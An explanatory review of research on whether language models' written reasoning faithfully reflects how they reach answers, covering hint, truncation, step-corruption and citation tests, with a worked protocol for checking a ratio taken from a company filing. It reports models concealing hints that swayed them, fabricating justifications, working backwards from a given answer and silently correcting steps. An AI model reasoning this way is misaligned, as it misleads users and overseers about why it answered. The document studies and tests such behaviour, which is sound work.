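*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. Asked for its perimeter, a model writes that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13, adds the three sides and answers 30. If the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model may write the same working but put 32 in the last step, without mentioning where the 32 came from.

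As with the colleague's figure in the Orrin Tools example, the model may have taken 32 from the prompt and then written reasoning to match. A tester can't tell from the text alone, so they have to change something and see whether the answer changes.

Barez and colleagues set four conditions that reasoning steps must meet to explain an answer, and no single test covers all four. Changing a step should be able to change the answer, the answer should depend on the steps and not on some other influence, the steps should include every important cause, and the logic should be sound. They apply the last condition loosely, since the steps can accurately describe bad logic that the model used.

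Many researchers skip such tests. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on stepwise reasoning, and 21.7% treated the written steps as an account of what the model had computed. Three of the 13 law and finance papers did so, but that sample is too small to say much about the field.

### Planting a hint

The best-known test adds a hint to the prompt and checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. It goes back to a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues. As Barez and colleagues describe it, Turpin's team rearranged multiple-choice options so that the right one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations supported whichever option they had chosen and never mentioned the pattern.

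Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* extended the idea to reasoning models by adding six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. A model rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

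Young reused the six kinds of hint in a larger test, which works like this:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. If it switches to the hinted option, the case counts as influenced.
4. A judge checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The disclosure rate is the share of cases where the hint influenced the answer and the model acknowledges it, out of all cases where the hint influenced the answer. A low rate shows that the written reasoning often omits something that affected the answer. It doesn't show that the steps are false, or how often the reasoning omits influences other than planted hints.

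Chance is one confound. If a model first answers correctly and then changes its answer for a reason unrelated to the hint, it will sometimes pick the hinted option, because there are only three wrong ones. If its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the test counts this as a failure to disclose, even though the hint didn't affect the answer.

### Disclosure rates in newer models

Young tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, excluding the hint that only reordered the options, which rarely worked. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the models had acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The table gives percentages for eight models. The second column comes from a looser method that accepts certain keywords and sends the remaining cases to three other models. The last two columns count keywords only, separately for the reasoning and for the answer a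 user would see.

| | Sonnet judge | Looser method | Keywords in reasoning | Keywords in answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 94.7 | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0 | 71.9 | 89.6 | 1.3 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3 | 96.0 | 97.8 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 72.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1 | 91.2 | 93.8 | 9.2 |
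| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 79.9 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 37.1 | 59.5 | 29.8 |

DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate of 74.8% in Young's test is nearly twice the 39% in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge counted more kinds of statements as acknowledgment, and that the model itself may have changed. Comparing the two studies therefore can't establish whether models have become more open. Comparisons within Young's test are more reliable. Model size hardly affected the rate there, but the newer model had a higher rate in both the DeepSeek and Qwen families (68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B, against 56.3% for the older QwQ-32B).

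How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They acknowledged an answer from a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time and a Stanford professor's opinion 53.9% of the time. When the hint was a claim that the model had chosen the option itself in an earlier conversation, the rate was only 35.5%.

For the professor's opinion, the looser method gives 97.3% instead of 53.9%. It counts any mention of the professor, whereas the Sonnet judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's view. A model might write that the professor favors C, say it will check for itself, and then arrive at C. The definition of disclosure determines whether such a case counts, and the choice of definition changes the result by more than 40 points.

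The judging prompt also included only the first 4,000 characters of the reasoning, or roughly 1,000 tokens. OLMo-3-7B's reasoning had a median length of 3,818 tokens. The Sonnet judge probably received the same shortened text, in which case it would have missed any mention of the hint after that point.

Young goes too far in interpreting the gap between reasoning and answer as systematic suppression. The prompt asked for exactly one option, which left no natural place in the answer to mention a hint. The gap still matters to users who see only the answer.

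There seem to be no comparable figures for the strongest closed models of 2026. Outsiders can't run the full test on a model if its developer hides the reasoning.

### Cutting the steps short or corrupting them

Another kind of test changes the reasoning steps but not the prompt. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model. They cut off its reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. In a separate test, they replaced one sentence with a version containing a mistake, let the model continue from there, and then asked for an answer.

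A tester might change the triangle's third side from 13 to 16 in the written steps. A model that follows its steps will then answer 33. If it still answers 30, the changed step apparently had no effect on the answer.

Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the original reasoning remained, and used the area above that curve as a score. A score of 0 means that the change never affected the answer, and higher scores mean that the answer depended more on the steps. These are the results for six of their eight tasks, with accuracy in percent:

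| | Truncation score | Mistake score | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

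The written steps changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time in algebra but less than 10% of the time in OpenBookQA and ARC. Answers could depend on the steps without becoming much more accurate. LogiQA had the second-highest dependence scores, but the steps raised accuracy there by only one point.

Replacing the reasoning with dots brought no gain in accuracy, as Wei and colleagues had found earlier, so the extra length alone did not help. Accuracy barely changed when another model paraphrased the reasoning, so the exact wording did not carry useful information beyond its meaning.

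If the answer changes, the steps had some effect on it, but an unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have used the steps even if it could have reached 30 without them. It may also have corrected 16 to 13 without writing the correction down. Barez and colleagues describe models doing this with their own mistakes, so that the final answer is right although the written steps don't lead to it. A model that corrects its steps this way would look as if it had ignored them.

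The strength of the model's initial belief also confounds tests that compare answers with and without written steps. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that the answers stay the same mostly when the model already strongly favors one, and that unfaithful reasoning is more common when its initial belief is weak. An unchanged answer is therefore a poor measure of unfaithful reasoning.

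Later researchers adapted these tests to single answers. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) replaces everything after each step in turn with filler, and treats the remaining steps as unfaithful once replacing them no longer changes the answer. Tutek and colleagues instead train the model to forget what one step states, then have it answer the question again without any written reasoning. If the answer changes, the step contained something the model relied on. This method avoids giving the model unnaturally broken text, but it requires access to the model's parameters.

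### Asking the question both ways round

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models the same comparison in both directions, for example whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina and whether the salt flat is south of the river. One answer has to be yes and the other no. The test used no planted hints or damaged steps, which are artificial.

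Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question 99% of the time, citing India's location in the Northern Hemisphere. It also answered no to the second 63% of the time, often on the grounds that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Each argument is passable alone, but the model can't have applied the same rule to both questions.

The experiment used 4,834 pairs of questions about places, people, books, films and similar subjects. Each model answered every question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, which means at least 15 of the 20 answers were the same. The model also had to lean toward yes or no on that type of question, and its answers to the question it got wrong more often had to lean the same way.

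Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the test with five models that could answer "N/A" when neither yes nor no was clearly right. These are the percentages of unfaithful pairs:

| | Yes or no only | "N/A" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 | 12.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 | 4.76 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17 | 1.03 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.06 |

Permission to refuse reduced the problem in four of the five models but didn't eliminate it in any. Reasoning models had low rates even without that permission, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 0.04%, when it could use 1,024 tokens for thinking. With 64,000 tokens its rate rose to 0.25%, because it sometimes invented reasons for an answer to questions it had declined to answer with 1,024.

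The wording of a question may also affect which facts a model recalls, so an inconsistent pair may reflect unstable memory rather than an argument built to fit a chosen answer. Arcuschin and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence against this explanation. For the median model, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed in about 18% of unfaithful pairs. In Llama 3.3 70B, a simple predictor trained on the model's internal activations from before it wrote any reasoning explained about two-thirds of the variation in how strongly it leaned toward yes or no across question types. The leaning therefore partly existed before the reasoning, although this doesn't prove that it caused the answers.

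Ambiguous questions are a bigger problem for the low rates than for the high ones. After several rounds of filtering, a human check still found about 2% of the pairs ambiguous. One of the unfaithful pairs was about which of two cities is smaller, and sources disagree about the area of one of them. Ambiguity can't explain GPT-4o-mini's 13.49%, but it could explain much of a rate below 2%. Rates fell from 3.2% to 19.6% in earlier versions of the test to between 0.04% and 13.5% as the filters improved.

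A low rate of inconsistency doesn't show that the written reasoning produced the answer, because a model that always recalled the right answer and then wrote unrelated steps would be perfectly consistent.

### Judging a single answer

Most of these tests give a rate for a model or a task, but a user wants to know about a particular answer. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well existing methods judge single cases. They collected more than 1,000 pieces of reasoning by four models on logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts labeled each one as faithful or unfaithful and discarded the cases they couldn't agree on.

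The experts couldn't observe what the models had computed, so they looked for visible signs of unfaithful reasoning, such as skipped steps, contradictions, or a selective explanation that seemed to start from the answer. The labels therefore record whether reasoning looked unfaithful to an expert, and that judgment could be wrong.

The table shows how well three methods identified the unfaithful cases. The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that were unfaithful with the share of unfaithful cases the method caught, and 100 is perfect. "Judge" is another language model that reads the full reasoning.

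| | Algebra: mistakes | Algebra: truncation | Algebra: judge | Biology: mistakes | Biology: truncation | Biology: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7 | 53.3 | 67.8 | 51.6 | 48.3 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.2 | 28.6 | 73.3 | 53.8 | 48.0 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6 | 10.7 | 54.5 | 15.4 | 35.7 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0 | 30.3 | 41.6 | 44.4 | 63.2 | 42.5 |

These scores are less impressive than they look. About a third of the cases in the benchmark are unfaithful, so a method that flagged every case would get an F1 score of about 50. On algebra, where the experts labeled 26% of Qwen's cases unfaithful, flagging every case would give 41, and truncation scored lower.

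Shen and colleagues conclude that language-model judges consistently do best, although truncation beat the judge on Gemini's biology answers. The judges also have an unfair advantage because they read the same text as the experts and can react to the same visible flaws. When a truncation test disagreed with the label, the test might sometimes have been right.

Later work hasn't solved the problem. *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds a score from a model's internal states and from how its uncertainty changes as it reasons. On FaithCoT-Bench's logic questions, the score ranked a randomly chosen faithful case above an unfaithful one only 54% to 60% of the time, depending on the model, where chance is 50%. On the questions about misconceptions, it did so 66% to 80% of the time.

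### Measuring what each step depends on

In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) draw a graph of which earlier steps each step logically needs. They then measure which earlier steps the model's predictions actually depend on.

In the triangle example, the final sum needs the earlier step that found the third side to be 13. The method compares the probabilities that the model gives to the final line under three conditions: with only the question in view, with the question and the needed step, and with everything written so far. The shift from the question alone to the needed step is dependence that the reasoning accounts for, D2. Any further shift when the other steps come into view is dependence that it doesn't account for, D1. Adding these up over all steps gives

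unfaithfulness = D1 / (D1 + D2)

The other dimension is efficiency. If the model also worked out the triangle's area, that step would not contribute to the answer, and any dependence it involved would count as inefficient. Inefficiency is the share of total dependence (D1 and D2 combined) that involves such unused steps.

Liu and colleagues tested the unfaithfulness score by giving models secret help and telling them not to mention it. When Qwen3-30B received its own earlier answer with an expert's endorsement, unfaithfulness at the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on the MATH benchmark, from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder math benchmark, and from 5.5% to 7.7% on questions that combine several facts. A secret outline of the solution raised the score for the whole response, from 17.7% to 18.9% on MATH and from 26.0% to 32.8% on the multi-fact questions. Each kind of help therefore raised the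 score for the part of the response it should affect, but some of the changes are too small to reveal hidden help in a single answer.

Unfaithfulness was not consistently linked to wrong answers. When Qwen3-30B answered incorrectly, unfaithfulness over the whole response was slightly higher on both math benchmarks and slightly lower on the multi-fact questions. The pattern was reversed for unfaithfulness at the final answer. Inefficiency was not consistently linked to wrong answers either. Removing the dead ends and having the model answer again usually changed accuracy by no more than half a point.

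Across all models and datasets, unfaithfulness at the final answer correlated with the model's uncertainty about that answer, with coefficients from 0.33 to 0.80. Some of this correlation may follow from how the unfaithfulness score works. If the needed steps already make the answer certain, other steps can hardly change it, so both unfaithfulness and uncertainty will be close to zero.

FaithCoT-Bench seems to contradict the finding about wrong answers. Its experts labeled the reasoning unfaithful for 204 of 393 wrong answers (52%) but only 185 of 790 right ones (23%). However, the two studies measure different things. FaithCoT-Bench counts a skipped step or a contradiction as a sign of unfaithfulness, and either can also cause a wrong answer. Its totals also mix weak models with strong ones and hard subjects with easy ones, which could produce a link between wrong answers and unfaithful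 reasoning even if there were none for any given model and subject. In both studies, a right answer didn't guarantee faithful reasoning.

The new score also doesn't directly measure how much the answer depends on the prompt, because all three conditions include the question. It measures dependence among the steps, so a hint that affects the answer without passing through the steps shows up only indirectly.

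### Easy hints and hard tasks

Critics of the hint tests object that a model can copy the letter from a hint such as "the answer is C" without reasoning or writing about it, however hard the question is. A hint that took several steps to work out would be harder to use without writing about it, so low disclosure rates for easy hints may be weak evidence about tasks that need long reasoning.

In Lanham and colleagues' addition problems, written steps changed the answer more often as the sums grew from two numbers to 16. But written steps can still misrepresent how a model solved a difficult problem. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a Claude model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. An analysis of its internal activity found that it had worked backwards from the hint and written down an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

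Arcuschin and colleagues found that models take similar shortcuts without hints on problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition. In one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find the exponents for which an equation has whole-number solutions. It tried a single example with exponent 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every exponent from 2 upwards. The final answer was right, but the reasoning contains no such examination. In all three pairs tested, the reasoning model took fewer of these shortcuts than the ordinary model from the same developer.

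The objection is sound about the limits of tests that use easy hints, but it doesn't establish that reasoning on hard tasks is faithful. A better test would plant a hint that takes several steps to use.

### Leaving out a cause or giving a false one

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests wrongly treat an incomplete account as a false one. No short text can describe everything that happens inside a model, so leaving out the hint doesn't make the rest of the account untrue.

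The study tested three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. By the usual hint test, the reasoning was unfaithful in at least 80% of the cases where a hint influenced the answer. Other tests were then applied to those same cases. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. With the forgetting method, at least half of the testable cases for Llama-3.2-3B contained a step that the model relied on. Further analysis showed that part of a hint's influence can pass through written steps that never mention the hint.

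This is good evidence that the written steps can affect the answer even when they don't mention a hint. But a step that affects the answer can still mislead the reader. For example, the invented 0.8 in the trigonometry problem may well have helped the model arrive at 4.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question. If n of them switch to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k random picks mentions it is

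1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 picks. The model was able to mention the hint and often just didn't, which fits the idea of an incomplete account.

A 90% chance that at least one of 16 sampled responses mentions the hint is less reassuring for someone who reads only one response. If the disclosure rate were the same for every question, a single response would mention the hint only about 13% of the time. For the other two models, the chance of at least one mention in 16 samples stayed below 50%. When the hint was in the question's metadata or was a visual mark next to an option, more samples made little difference for any model.

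How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on whether the hint is correct. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that uses a correct hint without mentioning it has left something out, but its written steps may still be a valid route to the answer. The hint test scores this the same as inventing a calculation to justify a wrong answer.

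### Steps that the model needs

The most promising defense of written reasoning is that if a model can't do a calculation in a single round of computation, it has to write out the intermediate results and use them to reach its answer.

In Lanham and colleagues' tests, the model's answers depended most on the written steps in algebra, where it got only 28% right without them, and least on easy science questions, where it got 96% right without them. In FaithCoT-Bench, inserting mistakes into the reasoning of the two small open models identified unfaithful reasoning better in algebra than in biology. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the tighter links between steps in mathematics.

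Whether a model needs written steps depends on the model as well as the task. On seven of the eight tasks, written steps changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. Larger models also depended less on written steps when solving the same addition problems. A 2026 model may not need to write out steps that a 2023 model did, so the old algebra scores can't be assumed to apply to it.

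A model's explanation of even simple arithmetic can differ from the method it used. Barez and colleagues cite an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined a remembered estimate of the total with a separate calculation. When it was asked how it got the answer, its explanation gave the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

A written step can be necessary for an answer without being its real source. Suppose a model is asked for the perimeter of a triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13, and is given a false hint that the answer is 32. It can't add up the sides without writing the sum down, and it writes "5 + 12 + 13 = 32". Changing that line would change the answer, so the step would pass a corruption test. Only asking again without the hint would reveal where the 32 came from.

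## What the steps shown with a filing answer can prove

When a model gives NVIDIA's interest coverage ratio as 128.3 and shows its steps, a reviewer can ask whether the steps are correct, whether the filing supports them, and whether they produced the answer. A yes to one of these questions is only weak evidence of a yes to the others.

Support is the easiest to check because the reader only has to look for 32,972 and 257 under the right column heading on the income statement. Checking correctness also requires some accounting knowledge. If the model divides fiscal 2023's operating income by fiscal 2024's interest expense, the step is wrong even though both figures are in the filing. If the 257 is missing from the filing and the model correctly fills it in from training, the step is correct but unsupported.

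The page can't show the cause, because a model that remembered 128.3 could write exactly the same division.

### Scoring steps against a reference solution

Xie, Orel and colleagues (2025), in *FINCHAIN*, score the correctness of each step as well as the final answer. Their 290 templates are short programs that fill a finance question with random numbers and compute a reference solution, typically in two to four steps. The scoring works like this:

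1. Software compares the wording of each model step with each reference step and gives a similarity between 0 and 1.
2. It multiplies that by 1 if the two steps' results are within 5% of each other, and by 0 if they aren't.
3. It finds the best match between the two lists of steps, keeping their order but allowing for extra, missing or merged steps. This gives a step score between 0 and 1.
4. The combined score is 0.9 × the step score + 0.1 × the final answer, which counts as 1 if it is within 5% of the reference and 0 otherwise.

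The 5% tolerance comes from auditing, where smaller deviations often count as immaterial. It is too loose for catching reading errors. A model that took NVIDIA's interest expense from the wrong column would use 262 instead of 257 and get 125.8 instead of 128.3. Both numbers are about 2% off, so both would pass.

These are the results for eight of the 26 models, in percent:

| | Combined score | Final answer correct |
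|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67.2 | 80.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.3 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4 | 65.4 |
| Fin-R1 | 58.1 | 52.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.2 | 29.0 |
| MetaMath-7B | 7.9 | 24.0 |

Llama-3.1-8B's answer accuracy is 52 points lower than GPT-4.1's, but its combined score is only 11 points lower. A correct step loses marks when its wording differs from the reference, so a score of 66 doesn't mean that a third of the steps were wrong. DeepSeek-R1's poor results may be due to the 4,096-token limit, which a reasoning model can use up before it answers.

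To validate the score, financial experts rated the reasoning in 100 responses. The rank correlation between their ratings and the combined score was 0.655, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The best ordinary measure of text similarity reached only 0.469. The 0.655 figure is probably slightly too high, however, because Xie and colleagues chose the 0.9/0.1 weighting to maximize agreement with human ratings.

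The numerical check contributes less to that agreement than one might expect. Without the final-answer term, the correlation was 0.64 at a 5% tolerance and 0.59 at a 75% tolerance, which is loose enough to accept 42.5 in place of 128.3. The experts' ratings of the reasoning also correlated above 0.94 with their ratings of the final answer, so they may have been judging much the same thing in both.

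The score can't show that the written steps produced the answer, however well it agrees with experts, because it depends only on the model's text and the reference solution. Two models that write the same steps get the same score, even if one remembered the answer and the other worked it out. FinChain's random numbers rule out a memorized result, but a model may have memorized the answer to a question about a real 10-K.

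### Asking another model to find the errors

A reviewer with hundreds of answers to check may use a second model to check them. In *FinReasoning*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of proofreading on long Chinese financial texts. They planted one to three errors in each text, based on mistakes five language models had made in a pilot study. The model being tested had to find the faulty sentence, explain the error and correct it.

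The table gives average scores out of 100 for 19 models. The location score is an F1 score, and language-model judges graded the explanations and corrections.

| Type of error | Location | Explanation | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 20.6 | 49.9 | 50.4 |
| Facts | 40.0 | 57.7 | 58.5 |
| Logic | 21.5 | 62.8 | 62.2 |

The judges graded the models' explanations of errors and their corrections nearly the same, which doesn't support Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that models can explain errors but struggle to correct them. The gaps of 10 to 24 points behind that conclusion come from two measures of how closely the model's text resembles the reference, and a good correction can use different words.

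Locating the error seems to be the main difficulty. A checking model should do better on the working for a single ratio because it is much shorter than these texts. But dividing one year's profit by another year's interest is a logical error, and the models were about half as good at locating logical errors as factual ones.

Across all three tasks and error types, Doubao-Seed-1.8 averaged 67.2 and GPT-5 averaged 64.4. Fin-R1 averaged only 22.8, so its tuning for finance evidently didn't make it good at finding errors.

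### Citations attached to a settled answer

A page number beside a figure may not show where the model found it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), a paper on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. For example, a model can answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite any passage that agrees.

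Some systems are designed to generate the answer first and then run a separate search for a passage to cite. The citation may be useful to the reader, but it can't show where the answer came from.

The experiment used Cohere's Command R+, a model trained to answer with citations. Wallat and colleagues had it answer real user questions from five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase for which it had cited a passage, such as "Emperor penguin", added the phrase to the end of a different passage, and asked again. If the model now cited the altered passage for the same phrase, it had apparently matched words instead of tracing its source.

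That happened in 12% of cases when the doctored passage was random (116 of the 936 in which the model repeated the phrase). The rate was 57% for passages the model had considered relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

The test found that a planted phrase misled the model up to 57% of the time. It did not measure how often the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful, so the abstract goes too far in describing up to 57% of citations as made to fit an answer the model already had. A passage on the right topic that happens to include the right words can also look like genuine support. The test covered only one model, in a compressed version, with a prompt template that had it write the answer without citations before writing it again with them.

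The equivalent test for NVIDIA would be to print "257" at the foot of a page about leases and see whether the model cites that page for interest expense. The citation would pass Nandula's quote check, because the page exists and contains the number.

### Changing a step and letting the model finish

To test the cause directly, a tester can take the model's own working on the NVIDIA question and stop it just before the division:

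```
Operating income, fiscal 2024: 32,972
Interest expense, fiscal 2024: 257
```

The tester changes 32,972 to 23,972 in the written step and lets the model continue. If the model answers 93.3, it used the written step. If it answers 128.3, it may have ignored the step or gone back to the income statement for the right figure. To find out which, the tester removes the income statement from the prompt and runs the same altered steps again.

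| Answer with the statement | Answer without it | Likely source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 93.3 | 93.3 | The written step |
| 128.3 | 93.3 | The income statement |
| 128.3 | 128.3 | Memory from training |

Both inputs must be in the steps before the statement is removed, and 32,972 must not appear anywhere else in them. The tester should also run the unaltered steps several times to confirm that the model normally gets 128.3. A model told to use only the context may refuse to answer without the statement, and the test would then be inconclusive.

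A tester who cuts a model's steps short while the income statement is still in the prompt learns very little about the steps, because the model can take its answer from the statement. In a similar test on school math, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*, gave a small Qwen model 1,000 problems with the teacher's answer key and told it to explain each solution as if working it out. They then cut each explanation after the first 10% and asked for an answer. The model was right 99.7% of the time with the key still in the prompt and 12.6% with it removed. Explanations written without a key scored 11.3% at the same point, so the early answers had come from the key and not from the explanation.

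Removing the statement also removes everything the model computed while reading it. The middle row of the table therefore shows that the statement supplied the answer, but not whether the model referred back to it or had already reached 128.3 before writing anything.

With an open model, a tester can also alter the model's internal state or block its access to the text. Liu and Liu worked with a model that carries forward a compressed internal summary of what it has read and can also look back at the text. Erasing a risk disclosure from that summary removed about two-thirds of the disclosure's influence on the investment judgment, even though the disclosure was still in the text. Blocking the model from looking back had an effect of similar size. A tester could likewise block access to the income statement from the altered step onward and see whether the model still reached 128.3 from what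 it had carried forward.

### What a model is likely to do with the altered step

In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) changed numbers in the written steps of math word problems. GPT-4 recovered most often when the altered number had been copied from earlier text, because the right value was still in that text. It recovered less often from an altered calculation, and least often when the wrong value appeared twice. NVIDIA's operating income is a copied number, so 128.3 would not be surprising if the model could still read the income statement.

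All three models in the study also recovered more often from large errors than from small ones, so a tester should try changes of different sizes. Swapping two other digits gives 32,792 and a ratio of 127.6, which is harder to notice than 93.3.

A model can recover from an error in its steps openly or silently. If it writes "the statement gives 32,972, not 23,972" and then answers 128.3, the steps still explain the answer, but they don't if it gives 128.3 without mentioning the correction. When Yee and colleagues told the models to be careful to notice and fix mistakes, all three made more open corrections and generally fewer silent ones. A filing prompt could easily include the same request.

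The open correction is also the only result that is faithful to both the written steps and the filing. An answer of 93.3 follows the steps but contradicts the filing, while an answer of 128.3 that doesn't mention the correction matches the filing but doesn't follow from the steps.

That distinction affects how to read the largest test of this kind. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) inserted a flawed argument at the start of the reasoning of 12 open models, across 7,186 problems. A case counted as faithful if the output was coherent both with and without the insertion, and the insertion changed either the reasoning's conclusion or the answer. Only 50.3% of cases passed. Most failures came from incoherence, such as an answer that departed from the preceding argument without explanation.

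By that definition, a model also fails if it openly rejects the flawed argument and returns to its original conclusion, because its answer hasn't changed. For an analyst, this would be the best behavior, so a test on filings should count it separately.

In one of the seven tasks, the model had to decide whether a table supports a claim, which resembles work on a filing. The average on that task was 57.9%, ranging from 22.6% for gpt-oss-20b to 89.8% for Qwen3-32B. But the tables came from scientific papers, and the inserted text was a whole argument rather than a single wrong figure.

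Nobody seems to have published the altered-step test on company filings. Liu and Liu come closest, but they removed disclosures from 10-Ks and did not alter the model's written steps. Any claim about how often a model's written steps produced the coverage ratio it gives is therefore extrapolated from math problems, exam questions and scientific tables.

Models may well behave differently on filings, because they have seen many of the numbers before. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for silent corrections that models make when no one has tampered with their steps, and found them only where the test questions had probably been in the training data.

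A tester can deal with memory by altering the filing as well as the step. Suppose the income statement now gives operating income as 29,372, with every related total adjusted to match, and the tester changes the model's written step to 23,972. Each source then leads to its own ratio:

- 23,972 / 257 = 93.3 if the model used the written step
- 29,372 / 257 = 114.3 if it used the statement
- 32,972 / 257 = 128.3 if it used its memory

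This version needs no second run without the statement, and a model under a context-only instruction has no reason to refuse.

### When the provider shows only a summary

The altered-step test requires access to the reasoning itself, which users of the leading closed models often don't have. For instance, the setting that Anthropic's guide recommends shows a summary of the model's thinking.

A reader can still check a summary for correctness and support, but if the summary wrongly gives interest expense as 275, the mistake may be in the thinking or only in the summary. A summary can also omit mistakes that the model corrected. If the model first wrote 23,972 and then changed it to 32,972, the summary may mention only the corrected figure.

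A summary of the reasoning is even less useful for testing whether the reasoning caused the answer. Editing the summary doesn't change the answer, because the model didn't use the summary to produce it. Outsiders usually can't edit the underlying reasoning either. Han and colleagues left closed models out of their main results because many providers check that the reasoning hasn't been tampered with. They tried putting the flawed argument in an extra conversation turn instead, but the models often mistook it for something the user had written.

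A tester can still change the prompt, by altering the filing or adding a wrong ratio attributed to a colleague, and see whether the answer changes. This shows what influenced the answer, but not whether the influence went through the steps. If the summary leaves out the colleague's figure, the thinking may have left it out too, or it may have been dropped when the thinking was summarized.

### Reasons given for refusing

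If the model declines to calculate the ratio and writes, "These pages give no interest expense for fiscal 2024," the same three questions apply to that sentence.

Support for a refusal is harder to check than support for a figure. A reader can confirm from one line that interest expense was 257, but has to go through every page supplied to confirm that it is missing. That takes a minute or two for five pages. For a whole 10-K, the reader will probably search for "interest expense" and could miss a note that calls it something else.

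A model's reason for refusing can be true of the pages and still not justify the refusal. "The filing does not define interest coverage" is accurate for most 10-Ks, but a model should know the formula. A missing interest expense figure doesn't justify refusing either if the model can calculate it from other lines on the statement. The refusal is justified only if the answer depends on the missing item and nothing else on the pages can replace it.

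To test why the model refused, the tester puts the missing line back. If the model now answers 128.3, the missing line was at least part of the reason. If it still refuses, there is another cause, perhaps a clause in the prompt like SECQUE's ban on suggesting "your own solutions". As a control, the tester adds an unrelated line of similar length instead, to check whether any change to the page would make the model answer.

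The tester can also change the written reason to "Interest expense, fiscal 2024: 257" while the interest line is still missing, then let the model continue. If the model replies that the figure isn't on the page, it checked the page again. If it answers 128.3 instead, it didn't check, and its refusal depended on what it had written.

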